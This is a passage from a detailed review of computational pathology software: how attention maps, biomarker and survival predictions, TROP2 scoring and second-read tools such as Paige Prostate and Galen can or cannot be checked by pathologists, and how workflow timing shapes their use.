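The original method also treats tiles as independent, which *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) calls its most important limitation. Newer models share information between tiles before pooling, which helps them capture tissue architecture. However, a bright tile may then have a high weight because of something elsewhere on the slide.

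Whether a pathologist can check the final score depends on the training label. If the label was "contains cancer", the pathologist can look for cancer, and the map may show where to start. Outcome-trained models often use the same method with a gene test result or survival time as the label. They output the probability of a mutation or a risk of death, and the pathologist can confirm only that the bright tiles on the map contain tumour.

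### Testing attention maps

Researchers often present a map next to a pathologist's outline of the tumour, as *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) does for a squamous cell lung cancer. A good overlap makes it less likely that the model relied on pen marks or the edge of the tissue. It does little to explain why the score was high, since a tumour can contain features that raise the score and others that lower it. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* treats its maps only as qualitative evidence, because the model had no labels for anything smaller than a slide.

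A stricter test is to change the slide and check how the score changes. Researchers can keep only the highlighted tiles and check whether the prediction holds (sufficiency), or remove them and check whether it fails (necessity). *GCE-MIL* (2026) adds recoverability, which is roughly whether one can extract a definite set of tiles from the graded weights, and reports that existing attention methods fail on all three. The paper also proposes a replacement method, so its authors had some interest in finding failures. Still, the three-tile slide would also fail a necessity test, because removing the brightest tile strengthens the prediction.

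Developers can train directly for sufficiency, as Jung, Choi and Kim (2026) did in *ReaMIL* by training a model to reach a confident answer from as few tiles as possible. When the model had to tell two common types of lung cancer apart, about eight tiles were enough on average to keep its confidence in the correct type at 90%. A pathologist could look through eight tiles in a minute or two. But other tiles might have served equally well, and pathologists can already distinguish these cancer types, so they can check the model's answer. If a survival model selected eight tiles, a reviewer could look through them just as quickly but would have no way to check its prediction.

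Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, argue that highlighting methods are measurement tools, not explanations. They define an explanation as a claim that an experiment could refute, such as that a score rises wherever there is dead tissue. Their prototype slide viewer lets a user test such a claim by moving a window across the tissue. It also uses a general-purpose image-and-text model to measure how well the claim predicts the classifier's output. The viewer could reveal that a model depends on something irrelevant, but it is probably more useful to a developer or a laboratory validating a tool than to a pathologist reviewing routine cases.

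There is very little evidence on whether explanations help reviewers. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises a questionnaire and interview study in which pathologists preferred simple visual explanations that matched how they make a diagnosis. This preference doesn't show that the explanations improve their judgement. The same paper describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 41 participants, conducted outside pathology. Participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust a system when it came with a misleading explanation, although it made the same wrong decisions without one. A heatmap that highlights the tumour could easily lead pathologists to trust a wrong score in the same way.

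### Base models and clusters

The network that turns tiles into numbers is usually trained separately, because a graphics processor can't hold the entire network and all of a slide's tiles at once. Developers can train it on unlabelled slides with a self-supervised task, then add a small scoring layer and train that on whatever labels they have. According to Song and colleagues, the network typically turns a tile of 256 by 256 pixels into 1,024 numbers, roughly 200 times fewer than the tile's colour values. Bae, Tsirigos and colleagues (2026) write in *Spatially resolved tissue architecture and computational pathology in pancreatic cancer* that models trained without exhaustive manual annotation can detect cancer, identify its subtype and predict outcomes with high accuracy.

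None of the 1,024 numbers corresponds to a named feature, so a pathologist can't tell whether any one of them is right. Pathologists can check only the scoring layer's output, and only for some tasks. One base model might feed both a tumour detector, which a pathologist can check against the slide, and a survival score, which they can't check that way.

Tools built on the same base model also share its faults. If the model's outputs shift when a laboratory replaces its scanner, both the detector and the survival score may go wrong, but a reviewer will notice only the detector's errors. A laboratory that runs both tools could treat a sudden rise in the detector's errors as a reason to suspect the survival score.

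Clustering needs no labels at any stage. *An Unsupervised Learning Tool for Plaque Tissue Characterization in Histopathological Images* (Fraschini, Castagnola and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a plaque from a carotid artery, the kind of deposit that can cause a stroke. The program separated the tissue from the background, divided it into squares of 50 by 50 pixels and calculated four measures of texture for each square, including contrast and uniformity. The k-means algorithm then grouped squares with similar texture. The user has to choose the number of groups in advance, and a rule of thumb gave four. The pathologist sees the groups as an overlay.

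A pathologist can judge whether one colour matches the dead core of the plaque and another the fibrous cap. But they can't call a group wrong as they can a mitosis, because the program was given no correct answers to learn from. Fraschini and colleagues list six kinds of tissue that plaques may contain, so if all six were present, some would have to share a group.

The groups also depend on the clustering algorithm. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a second algorithm, the two sets of groups had an adjusted Rand index of 0.405, where 0 is the value expected from random grouping and 1 means identical groups. They describe the repeat as confirmation, which seems to overstate the agreement. If a laboratory reported the share of a plaque in group 3 as a score, changing the algorithm could change the score for the same tissue. The test covered four sections of one plaque, and the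 researchers left the comparison with pathologists' annotations to future work.

### Outputs that someone can verify and outputs that nobody can

Friends of Cancer Research's *Supporting the Application of Computational Pathology in Oncology*, a white paper from a group that included drug companies, software makers and an FDA scientist, divides novel outputs by whether they can be independently verified. A pathologist or an orthogonal test such as DNA sequencing can verify some, and the white paper calls the rest "black box" outputs. It suggests that the evidence a tool needs should depend partly on this difference. A tool that selects patients for a confirmatory test may need less evidence than one whose output alone decides treatment.

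The white paper also asks developers to state what tissue thickness, time since staining, scanner, scanner settings and sharpness of focus a tool can handle. It proposes that these tolerances can be wider when a person can independently check the output and should be narrower when nobody can. For example, if a mitosis counter mistakes a fold in the tissue for five dividing cells, a reviewer can see the mistake in the thumbnails. But if the fold moves a relapse risk from 18% to 24%, the reviewer can't tell from the number that it is wrong.

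An appendix illustrates the proposal with invented use cases. A program that looks for metastases as a diagnostic aid may work at either of two magnifications and has no minimum share of tumour. A program that predicts HER2 status for treatment decisions must work at the higher magnification, on tissue that is not frozen, contains at least 20% tumour and was fixed for a time within guideline limits.

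Narrower tolerances leave more slides without a score, and small or old biopsies will fail most often. The white paper doesn't test how narrow the tolerances need to be. It is a set of proposals from interested parties, and it states that it does not represent the FDA's views.

It also recommends overlays for black-box tools, both to show users how poor tissue affected the result and to increase their confidence. The first purpose is sound, but increasing confidence is risky if people trust a wrong answer more when it comes with an explanation.

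### Predicting PD-L1 or a mutation from a routine stain

Pathologists measure PD-L1 with an immunostain. Several research groups have trained models to estimate, from a routine slide stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the probability that the tumour is PD-L1 positive. A pathologist can confirm that the slide contains tumour, but the protein is invisible on it, so checking the prediction requires the immunostain.

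Researchers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Predicability of PD-L1 expression in cancer cells based solely on H&E-stained sections* (Faa, Fraschini and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results so far. A lung cancer model trained on 48 cases and tested on 82 reached 0.80 and misclassified some negative tumours as positive. A breast cancer model reached 0.91 to 0.93, though Friends of Cancer Research reports 0.854 for the same model on an independent set of cases. A third model, covering several cancers, reached 0.83 on frozen sections and 0.74 on paraffin sections. The paraffin figure is more relevant because laboratories embed most diagnostic tissue in paraffin.

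The immunostain is an imperfect check on the model because people read it. Faa and colleagues cite a study in which two pathologists agreed in 75% of cases when positivity was 1% and in 96% when it was 50%. If the model and the immunostain disagree about a tumour near the 1% mark, either could be wrong. Mutation predictions are easier to check because sequencing doesn't rely on anyone's estimate of a stain. Montezuma and colleagues mention models that predict *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer, and a laboratory can check such a prediction by sequencing the same tumour if there are enough tumour cells.

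A confirmatory test can correct a model's errors only for the patients who get the test. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours are PD-L1 positive, and a model detects 85% of the positives and clears 75% of the negatives. It flags 370 tumours, of which 170 are positive. If the laboratory stains only those 370, it corrects all 200 false alarms but misses the 30 positive tumours among the 630 that the model cleared. Those patients may miss out on immunotherapy, and the laboratory will have no record of the error. To measure how often this happens, the laboratory would have to stain some of the cleared tumours too. A random sample of 100 would contain about five positives.

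A patient whose biomarker is confirmed may still not benefit from the drug. Friends of Cancer Research describes a model that predicted HER2 status from routine slides with an AUC of 0.90 in the development group and 0.80 in an independent one. When researchers used it to predict response to the HER2 drug trastuzumab, it had a sensitivity of 0.56 and a specificity of 0.58. These add up to 1.14, compared with 1 for a test that picks patients at random.

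### Predicting relapse or survival

Pathologists cannot label tiles for a survival model because, as Song and colleagues point out, they know little in advance about which parts of a tumour determine its course. Developers therefore train these models on patient outcomes. Some of the models are close to routine use. According to Montezuma and colleagues, guidelines for managing prostate cancer are beginning to include the ArteraAI Prostate Test, and companies such as Stratipath and Owkin offer breast cancer tools as alternatives to molecular risk tests.

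A predicted risk can only be tested on a group of patients. If such a model gives one patient a 30% risk of relapse within ten years, that patient's outcome cannot show whether the score was right, since 30% of such patients should relapse and 70% should stay well. Among 200 patients with that score, about 60 should relapse, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 47 or above 73. If 90 relapse, the score is too low.

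That answer is not available until ten years later. By then the laboratory may have changed its stains and scanner, and every patient scored in the meantime will have had a score of unknown accuracy. Treatment can also make an accurate score look too high. If doctors respond to the 30% score with chemotherapy that prevents a third of relapses, only 40 of the 200 patients will relapse, rather than 60. Follow-up data from old trials can avoid the wait because the outcomes are already known, but those patients were treated, and their slides prepared, by the methods of the time.

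Researchers can sometimes make part of such a score visible. In bowel cancer, a model trained on outcomes drew attention to a pattern involving tumour cells next to fat, now called the tumour-adipose feature. Montezuma and colleagues report that pathologists can recognise this feature and that it independently predicts outcome in cancers of the digestive tract. A reviewer could then confirm that the feature is present, but could not see what else the model uses.

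### TROP2, where the cells are visible and the ratio is not

The TROP2 score for the lung cancer drug datopotamab deruxtecan falls between these cases. Its software, quantitative continuous scoring (QCS), is a supervised model trained on pathologists' annotations to find tumour cells and separate membrane from cytoplasm, so a reviewer can inspect both steps in an overlay. The membrane ratio is a fixed formula and was not learned from pathologists' scores or patient outcomes. A tumour is positive if at least 75% of its tumour cells have a ratio of 0.56 or lower.

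A pathologist can't follow the calculation by eye at that level of detail. A cell with a membrane darkness of 0.50 and a cytoplasm darkness of 0.40 has a ratio of 0.50/(0.50 + 0.40), or 0.556, and counts towards the 75%. If the membrane darkness is 0.52 instead, the ratio is 0.565 and the cell doesn't count. Across hundreds of thousands of cells, differences this small can determine whether a tumour is scored as positive.

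The formula does show which staining faults matter. If both compartments stain 10% darker, the ratio stays the same. But if a background haze adds 0.10 to each, the second cell's values rise from 0.52 and 0.40 to 0.62 and 0.50, its ratio falls to 0.554, and it now counts. Adding the same amount to both values always moves the ratio towards 0.5, so haze can turn a negative tumour positive but never the reverse. Pathologists can see haze even though they can't check the ratio.

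The first argument for software is that pathologists' scores had no clear correlation with patients' responses in TROPION-PanTumor01, an early trial of the drug, according to Montezuma and colleagues. The pathologists rated TROP2 with the H-score, which combines the strength of the stain with the percentage of cells that show it. One possible reason for the lack of correlation is that the H-score measures how much TROP2 a tumour has, while the ratio measures where in the cell it lies, which may matter for a drug that has to enter the cell.

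The evidence for the ratio is hard to interpret. Montezuma and colleagues attribute response rates of 32.7% and 10.3% to TROPION-PanTumor01, but the abstract they cite is about TROPION-Lung01, which compared the drug with the chemotherapy docetaxel. They don't specify which patients had the 10.3% rate, who could be those with a negative score or those with a positive score who received docetaxel. In the second case, the figures would show that the drug worked better than docetaxel in positive patients, which would also be true if it worked better in everyone. To show that the score identifies the right patients, researchers need response rates for both treatments in both positive and negative patients.

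Daiichi Sankyo's *TROPION-Lung17 TROP2 Biomarker Directed Phase 3 Trial of DATROWAY® Initiated* states that the earlier results came from retrospective analyses. The new trial is the first phase 3 trial to use the score to enrol patients, and it will compare the drug with docetaxel. Because it enrols only patients with a positive score, it can show whether the drug helps them but not whether patients with a negative score would have done just as well.

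Roche's *How AI-powered computational pathology is revolutionizing precision medicine* (2026) reports that results from 12 laboratories agreed in 94% of cases, and that 36 pathologists who reviewed the same samples agreed in 100%. Both figures come from Roche, which makes the test. The 94% is more informative than the 100%, because pathologists have little to disagree about when software does the measuring. It suggests that differences in staining and scanning between laboratories can still change some results.

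In April 2025 the FDA gave the test a Breakthrough Device Designation, which can speed up development and review but is not an approval. The designation covers a complete system, for which Roche specifies the antibody, staining machine, scanners and algorithm. In May 2026 Roche was offering a version for research use only and planned a full clinical launch for 2027. AstraZeneca's *DATROWAY® (datopotamab deruxtecan-dlnk) approved in the US* (2026) reports that the drug is already on sale in the United States for three uses, two in breast cancer. Choosing the right lung cancer patients remains unsolved. OncLive's *Beyond the Target* (2026), published in November, reports the oncologist Alissa Cooper's view that better patient selection is among the greatest needs for drugs of this type.

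### Checks that remain when the score is out of reach

A pathologist who can't verify a score can still check whether the software had a fair chance of getting it right:

- Tissue and scan quality: The pathologist looks for folds, ink, bubbles, poor fixation, background stain and blur, and confirms that the sample contains enough tumour.
- Intended population: The pathologist confirms that the tool's validation covers this kind of patient and sample. OncLive's *Ventana TROP2 (EPR20043) RxDx Device Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* describes the intended patients as people with previously treated, advanced, nonsquamous lung cancer and no gene alteration that another drug could target. The software might well return a number for a squamous tumour, but the designation doesn't cover that use.
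- Plausibility: The pathologist compares the score with the tumour's grade and stage and with other test results. A very low relapse risk for a high-grade tumour that has invaded blood vessels is a reason to look for a swapped slide or a missed region.
- Confirmatory testing: The pathologist orders an immunostain or sequencing if a suitable test exists. Repeating the same analysis on another slice can expose a bad stain, but any fault in the algorithm will affect both results.

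Pathologists have to use the plausibility check sparingly. A prognostic score is valuable because it sometimes contradicts the grade and stage. If pathologists reject it whenever it does, they will keep only the scores that match what they already knew. A surprising score is a good reason to recheck the slide and the sample, but if both are in order, the surprise alone does not show that the score is wrong.

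### Whether a pathologist should be able to change the number

If people can't estimate a quantity, letting them adjust it will probably make it worse. Suppose the software's figure for the share of qualifying cells is typically off by 2 percentage points and a pathologist's estimate by 10, and the errors are unrelated. Averaging the two gives a typical error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2^2 + 10^2}}{2} \approx 5.1$$

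percentage points, more than twice that of the software alone. The best possible mix would give the pathologist's estimate a weight of about 4%.

*iSight* (2026) provides some experimental support. Eight pathologists judged the location, intensity and quantity of immunostains, then saw a model's answers and could revise their own. The advice improved their accuracy to 70% for location, 60% for intensity and 56% for quantity, but the model alone achieved 79%, 70% and 68%. Four of the eight were residents, so a more experienced group might have come closer to the model's accuracy. However, people can see these features, and editing should do more harm when a score depends on features they can't see.

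Montezuma and colleagues compare computational scores with molecular tests. Pathologists rely on studies showing that a molecular test works as a whole, rather than verifying each result by eye, and they could treat a score like the TROP2 ratio the same way.

The main reply is that software errors are sometimes large. Suppose that in one case out of 50, the software analyses the wrong tissue and is off by 40 points. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) then rises from 2 points to about 6.0. Averaging its score with the pathologist's estimate now gives an error of about 5.8, so the software alone is no longer more accurate than the average. A pathologist who spots those cases and withholds the score brings the error among the remaining cases back to 2, without estimating the ratio. Validation studies can't replace this check, because they cover only the conditions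 tested, and a given slide may fall outside them.

Both arguments are compatible with a rule that lets the pathologist reject a sample, or correct the tumour outline and have the software recalculate the score, but not type in a different score. The pathologist could still influence the result under this rule. If 74% of cells qualify and the cut-off is 75%, excluding one doubtful region could make the tumour positive, and a pathologist who has already seen the 74% may judge that region to be more doubtful than it is.

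## Who starts the analysis and when the pathologist sees the score

A pathologist can reject a sample or redraw a tumour outline only if the result arrives in time to act on it. A laboratory must therefore decide who or what starts the analysis, and whether the score appears before, during or after the pathologist's own reading. These decisions are independent. For example, Paige Prostate, a program for detecting prostate cancer, processes each image as soon as scanning finishes, but in the use the FDA (2025) describes, it shows nothing until the pathologist has made a diagnosis. A pathologist can still read every case, whichever combination the laboratory chooses.

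### Default and on-demand analysis at Caltagirone

At the hospital in Caltagirone, automatic mode is the default. The system looks up each new slide's tissue type and stain in a table that staff maintain by hand and sends one request for every model listed for that combination, so a single bowel slide may trigger several analyses. These requests join the same queue as the ones pathologists make on demand, and the server processes them in order of arrival. If an analysis fails, the server makes up to three attempts before moving on, and the pathologist can see the failure in the slide list.

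Angeloni and colleagues timed 452 requests over six working days. The median time from request to delivered result was about two and a half minutes, and the slowest took more than 17. Running the model and drawing the map took a median of only 18 seconds, so most of the wait was presumably queueing and data transfer. The delay hardly matters in default mode, because the slide is usually waiting for the pathologist anyway. A pathologist who starts an analysis on demand has to wait for it, and the request gets no priority in the queue. A request behind 100 newly scanned slides would wait at least half an hour at 18 seconds a slide.

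To see the result in default mode, the pathologist has to open the slide in an image viewer and switch on the colours in a few manual steps. However, when a model sorts tiles into two classes, such as tumour and non-tumour, the system also places the five highest-scoring tiles in the slide's gallery. A pathologist may therefore see five tiles of suspected tumour before looking at the slide as a whole.

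### How a slide gets the wrong model

The table is only as accurate as the tissue type someone enters when the sample arrives. If that person enters "breast" for a prostate biopsy, the breast tumour detector will run and colour the prostate glands by their resemblance to breast cancer. Angeloni and colleagues call such mistakes extremely rare but give no rate. Staff can correct the entry while processing the sample, or the pathologist can rerun the slide on demand with the right model.

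Angeloni and colleagues also write that the table guarantees an appropriate model. This seems too strong, because tissue type and stain do not identify the disease. Their lung model has classes only for benign tissue and five growth patterns of adenocarcinoma, and the map colours every tile by its highest-scoring class. A squamous cell cancer would therefore appear as adenocarcinoma or benign tissue, even though the entry "lung" was correct. Similarly, the lymph node model was trained to find breast cancer metastases, but a lymph node may come from a patient with melanoma.

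The five models that predict gene alterations or survival run only on demand, after a pathologist has confirmed cancer. Without that step, the *BRAF* model would give a mutation probability for any bowel slide, including a healthy one. If 10 of a day's 100 bowel slides contained cancer, running the model by default would add 90 meaningless predictions to the records. A reviewer can see when a tumour detector has coloured normal tissue, but can't tell from a mutation probability of 58% whether the slide contains a tumour. Angeloni and colleagues note that a laboratory could easily run these models by default instead.

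The authorised use of ArteraAI Prostate, a model trained on patient outcomes, follows the same order. According to the FDA, a pathologist must first diagnose prostate cancer and then choose the slide with the highest Gleason score, which measures how abnormal the cancer's glands look. Someone checks the slide's image for blur, defects and missing tissue, then uploads it. The program returns ten-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. The pathologist confirms that the uploaded image contains cancer, approves the report and releases it to the treating doctor. The pathologist influences the predicted risks mainly by choosing the slide, so two pathologists who disagree about which slide has the highest Gleason score may receive different risks.

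The Caltagirone project tested the connections between systems, and none of its results affected a patient's care. The developers surveyed five of the department's pathologists. All five found the system intuitive, and four thought it could be very helpful in practice. The survey did not measure whether the pathologists noticed wrong results.

### Choosing the region, the tool and the settings

In user-directed analysis, the pathologist often begins by marking the region to score. This choice can decide the result even if the software counts every cell correctly. R&D World reports that PD-L1 cut-offs of 1% and 50% determine which treatments a patient can have and in what order. Suppose a lung tumour has three areas that stain differently:

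| Region | Tumour cells | Stained tumour cells | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% |
| B | 3,000 | 1,350 | 45% |
| C | 5,000 | 1,250 | 25% |
| Whole tumour | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |

PD-L1 scoring in lung cancer counts all the viable tumour cells on the slide, so the correct score here is 40%, which is below the 50% cut-off. A pathologist who marks only region A gets 70%, and one who marks A and B gets 55%. Both would place the patient in the wrong group.

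Other scores require the pathologist to look for the most abnormal area. For in situ hybridisation, a test that makes copies of the *HER2* gene visible inside cells, ASCO's *2023 HER2 Testing in Breast Cancer Update Summary Table* tells pathologists to scan the entire slide before counting at least 20 cells, or to use the protein stain to find areas likely to have extra copies. If a second group of neighbouring cells has more *HER2* signals and makes up over 10% of the tumour, the pathologist must count at least 20 cells there too and report them separately. An average over the whole tumour could hide such a group.

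Some researchers average the scores from several regions so that the choice of region matters less. *Determining HER2 Status by Artificial Intelligence* averaged three scores, two from small areas with at least 100 tumour cells each and one from a large area covering all the tumour on the slide. In the PD-L1 example, choosing A and B as the small areas would give an average of 51.7%, while choosing B and C would give 36.7%. The choice would change the score by 15 points instead of 45, but it could still put the patient on either side of the cut-off.

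Small regions also add chance error. If half of a tumour's cells stain and they are evenly mixed, a count of 100 cells will land within 10 percentage points of the true value 95% of the time, and a count of 1,000 within 3. Real tumours stain in patches, so the errors are larger. *The Performance and Clinical Applicability of HER2 Digital Image Analysis*, a systematic review, describes a 2019 study by Yim in which pathologists selected strongly stained fields until they had at least 1,000 tumour cells. The software was about as accurate as manual scoring (90.8% versus 91.7%). Because pathologists chose the fields, the result is weak evidence of how the software would perform on fields chosen by someone less skilled.

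The pathologist also has to choose a tool that fits both the stain and the cancer. For example, the company Lunit built one PD-L1 program for lung cancer around a single antibody, CAL10. PD-L1 antibodies from other makers can stain the same tumour differently, so the program might miscount slides prepared with them.

Some tools let users change settings, such as how dark a cell must be to count as stained. If 520 of 1,000 cells count as stained at one setting and 470 at a slightly stricter one, the tumour is above a 50% cut-off at the first setting and below it at the second. A laboratory can prevent this by fixing the settings when it validates the tool.

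If the score looks wrong, the pathologist can correct the region and run the analysis again. Rerunning it is useful when the first region included the wrong tissue, but it also lets people keep trying until they get the score they expect. Suppose the true score is 45%, the cut-off is 50% and scores from different regions typically vary around the true score by 5 points. One region has a 16% chance of reaching the cut-off, but the chance that at least one of three independent regions reaches it is 40%. A laboratory can guard against this by setting the rule for choosing regions in advance and keeping the result of every run.

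*Quantitative Image Analysis of HER2 Immunohistochemistry for Breast Cancer* (College of American Pathologists, 2018) includes a recommendation that laboratories make sure results are reproducible when different operators select the regions. It also includes an expert consensus opinion that the pathologist who finalises the case should verify by eye that the software analysed the correct region, and should check the annotated image and the result. The College also asks laboratories to keep the results and details of the algorithm, which would let someone reconstruct a rerun later.

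The College made this guideline inactive in January 2025. It no longer updates the supporting evidence but says that the recommendations may still be useful. Albert (2025) reports in *Working out AI validation and implementation* that the College's AI committee was preparing a broader guide to submit for publication in 2026. Digital image analysis remains part of the College's accreditation programme, according to the College of American Pathologists' *2025 Checklist Summary* (2025).

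### Before the pathologist looks

Karan Arora, an executive at the scanner maker Leica Biosystems, described to R&D World a score-first arrangement in which the software does the first PD-L1 analysis and the pathologist combines its result with their own observation. AIM-NASH and the Utrecht mitosis counter also work in this order. Showing the result first can direct the pathologist to a small cancer they might have overlooked. But it can also lead them to search unmarked tissue less and pull their own estimate towards the displayed one.

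The harm an early score does depends partly on which errors the tool tends to make. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (Saraf, Teng and colleagues, 2026) tested a prostate program on 150 slides. The program flagged all 109 slides with cancer and only 3 of the 41 benign ones. Its grade matched the expert grade on 57 of the 109, and it graded too high more often than too low. The developers had labelled precancerous and doubtful glands as cancer so that the program would miss fewer tumours. This makes sense for a program that shows pathologists where to look, but a pathologist who starts from its grade may also grade too high. The program also has no separate output for intraductal carcinoma, which is cancer growing inside existing ducts, so pathologists must look for that themselves.

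An early score can also change the order in which pathologists read cases. Suppose a pathologist has 20 cases that take 15 minutes each, and five contain cancer. In random order, the pathologist will finish a cancer case after 2 hours 38 minutes on average. If software puts all five first, the average falls to 45 minutes, while the average for benign cases rises to 3 hours 15 minutes. Total reading time is still five hours. If the software fails to flag a cancer, the pathologist will read that case among the benign ones and finish it after a little over three hours on average, but can still find the cancer. The main danger is that the pathologist will read the cases at the bottom of the list less carefully.

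Software can also order extra stains in advance. *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* describes a program that predicts from the routine slide whether a pathologist will want an immunostain, and requests one if so. Cases took an average of 33.4 minutes to diagnose with extra stains and 17.9 minutes without them, partly because the pathologist has to return to the case when the stain is ready. Ordering the stain early would avoid the second session. However, the program was trained on pathologists' past requests, so it will also reproduce any pattern of unnecessary ordering.

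### During the reading

When the software's output is available during the reading, the pathologist can check a doubtful area while the slide is still open. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports a Dutch trial of this approach in sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to which a breast cancer is likely to spread. The trial compared 100 specimens read with a program that outlines possible metastases and 90 read without it. On the routine slides, pathologists using the program found a larger share of the micrometastases (those under 2 mm), 8 of 10 compared with 7 of 14 without it, but these numbers are too small to estimate the benefit reliably.

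A pathologist can still overlook a metastasis that the software has outlined, as happened once in the trial. The outlines in that case were yellow and orange, which indicate low and intermediate suspicion. The number of outlines may partly explain the miss. Pathologists reviewed about 10 per slide, most of them false alarms such as blood vessels or nerves. The timed specimens had 11.7 slides on average, which would mean about 120 outlines in 3 minutes 41 seconds, or less than two seconds each.

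Concurrent reading also leaves no record of what the pathologist would have concluded alone. If the final report is wrong, the laboratory can't tell whether the pathologist made the mistake independently or took it from the software.

### After an independent first read

Both prostate detection tools in the FDA's comparison show their output only after the pathologist has made an initial diagnosis. Paige Prostate then marks the most suspicious point on the slide. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)* describes it as an aid for pathologists as they review the images. Galen Second Read, made by Ibex, analyses only cases that the pathologist has called benign. It flags slides with suspected cancer and displays a heatmap. The pathologist can then change the diagnosis, reject the flag or order more tests. Ibex may not market a flag, or the absence of one, as a diagnosis.

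In the Galen study, 12 pathologists read 772 slides with and without the software, with three pathologists per slide. In 113 readings, they first called a cancer slide benign, and they corrected 41 of these (36%) after seeing the software's flags. In 1,027 readings, they correctly called a slide benign at first, but they wrongly changed 36 of these. The numbers of corrections and wrong changes were similar only because about half of the slides contained cancer. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 benign first reads, of which 20 are missed cancers. At the same rates, pathologists using the software would catch about 7 of the missed cancers and wrongly change about 34 correct diagnoses. The FDA suggests that extra stains could prevent some such changes.

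Pathologists responded differently to the flags. One recovered 8 of 9 missed cancers but changed 11 of 86 correct benign readings. Two others had missed 11 cancers between them. They recovered none and wrongly changed only one reading. In a separate study of 347 cases, the software alone flagged 81% of the cases in which the original pathologist had missed a cancer. The studies used different cases, but the gap between 81% and 36% suggests that pathologists dismissed many correct flags.

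False alarms probably contributed to this. The software correctly left 91.6% of benign slides unflagged, but only 46.9% of benign cases, because one flagged slide flags the whole case. If a case has nine slides and each has a 91.6% chance of going unflagged, all nine will go unflagged only 45% of the time. Pathologists would have to look again at about half of their benign cases.

MobiHealthNews' *Paige receives FDA De Novo clearance for AI to detect prostate cancer* reports that Paige Prostate reduced missed cancers by 70% and false alarms by 24%. Galen can't reduce false alarms because it never analyses a slide that the pathologist has called cancer. Paige runs on every slide, so a pathologist who has diagnosed cancer may reconsider if Paige finds nothing suspicious.

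The Articulate Pro study tested Paige Prostate as a second read in routine care at three British National Health Service hospitals. Pathologists first recorded a diagnosis, then opened the software's output and resolved any major disagreement before signing the report. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the diagnosis or grade changed in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%). Local panels judged that five of these changes could have affected treatment or monitoring.

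In 9 of the 19 changes in grade, the final grade was the one the software had suggested. In the other 10, neither the first pathologist nor the software had given the final grade. In two cases, the software suggested a higher grade than the pathologist's, and the final grade was lower than both. Under the study's rules, 142 of the 386 cases went to adjudication. This included a second opinion, which may explain much of the benefit. Testing this would require sending a similar number of cases for a second opinion without using software to choose them.

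The first read was not always independent either. In one case, a pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. The pathologist recorded the case as benign, expecting the software to flag the area, which would support ordering the stain. The software flagged it, and the final diagnosis was low-grade cancer. Browning and colleagues acknowledge that expecting a second read changed the pathologist's behaviour. A pathologist who relies on the software in this way will miss a cancer if the software doesn't flag it.

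A second read also takes time. One of the three hospitals completed only 11 cases in the main second-read phase because data entry and mandatory adjudication took too long. Routine use would need less paperwork than a study, but someone would still have to resolve disagreements.

### Quality control before anyone looks

Automated quality control can influence a score before a pathologist sees the slide or the result. In August 2026, Leica Biosystems (2026) announced FDA clearance for software that checks slides while they are still on the scanner. It detects air bubbles, pen marks, clipped or missing tissue, blur and stripes in the image, so a technician can rescan the slide immediately. The company says the software detected up to 24% more artefacts that technicians had missed and reduced their hands-on review time by 69%. In the announcement, it doesn't report how often the software flagged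 good slides or passed bad ones. It does state that a user must review all images, but that user may be a technician and not the pathologist who signs the report.

Other programs check quality as part of their own analysis. Galen Second Read measures how much tissue an image contains and how much of it is blurred, and calculates a cancer score only if both values are within set limits. A slide can therefore lack a flag because the software found nothing suspicious or because it never calculated a score. If the display doesn't clearly distinguish the two, a pathologist may assume the software found nothing suspicious on a slide it never scored.

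A program that excludes part of a slide in effect selects the region to score. Suppose 5,200 of a tumour's 10,000 cells stain for PD-L1, giving a score of 52%. The software removes a blurred strip containing 1,000 tumour cells, 800 of them stained. The score is now 4,400 out of 9,000, or 48.9%, which falls below the 50% cut-off. The pathologist might ask for a new scan, but only if the software shows what it removed.

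A slide can pass quality control and still not show a metastasis clearly. In the Dutch lymph node trial, heat from the surgeon's instruments had damaged the tissue around one micrometastasis so badly that both the pathologist and the software missed it. It became visible only with an immunostain on a neighbouring slice. Heat damage is not among the six faults that Leica's program detects.

### Time saved and extra tests ordered

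In the Dutch trial, pathologists spent 3 minutes 41 seconds on a specimen's routine slides with the software and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, although the assisted specimens had more slides. That is about 19 seconds per slide with the software and 49 without it. The difference is large, but the researchers timed only 27 specimens, and one pathologist read 23 of them.

The effect on extra stains is less certain. Dutch guidelines require immunostains whenever a pathologist sees no metastasis on the routine slides, so the software could avoid stains only by helping to find a metastasis on those slides. Pathologists needed immunostains to detect 10 of 25 metastases with the software (40%) and 15 of 34 without it (44%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for metastasis size, the risk of needing stains was 32% lower with the software (95% interval 12% to 65%).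 The adjustment matters because the unassisted group happened to have more large metastases, which are easier to find. Such imbalances are more likely when, as here, researchers alternate the two methods every two weeks instead of assigning specimens at random.

In the last phase of Articulate Pro, pathologists could open the software's output at any point while reading a case. Browning and colleagues compared these 604 cases with 564 that the same hospitals had reported before the software arrived. The odds that a case needed immunostains fell by 50%, 57% and 67% at the three hospitals. For example, the odds fall by 50% if the share of cases needing stains drops from 40% to 25%. At one hospital, the average time to a finished report also fell by 30.1 hours, but this includes waiting time, so it doesn't measure how much working time pathologists saved. The researchers report no other major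 changes in how the laboratories worked, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out smaller ones, such as pathologists becoming more cautious about ordering stains during a study that counted them. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Paige, which makes the software.

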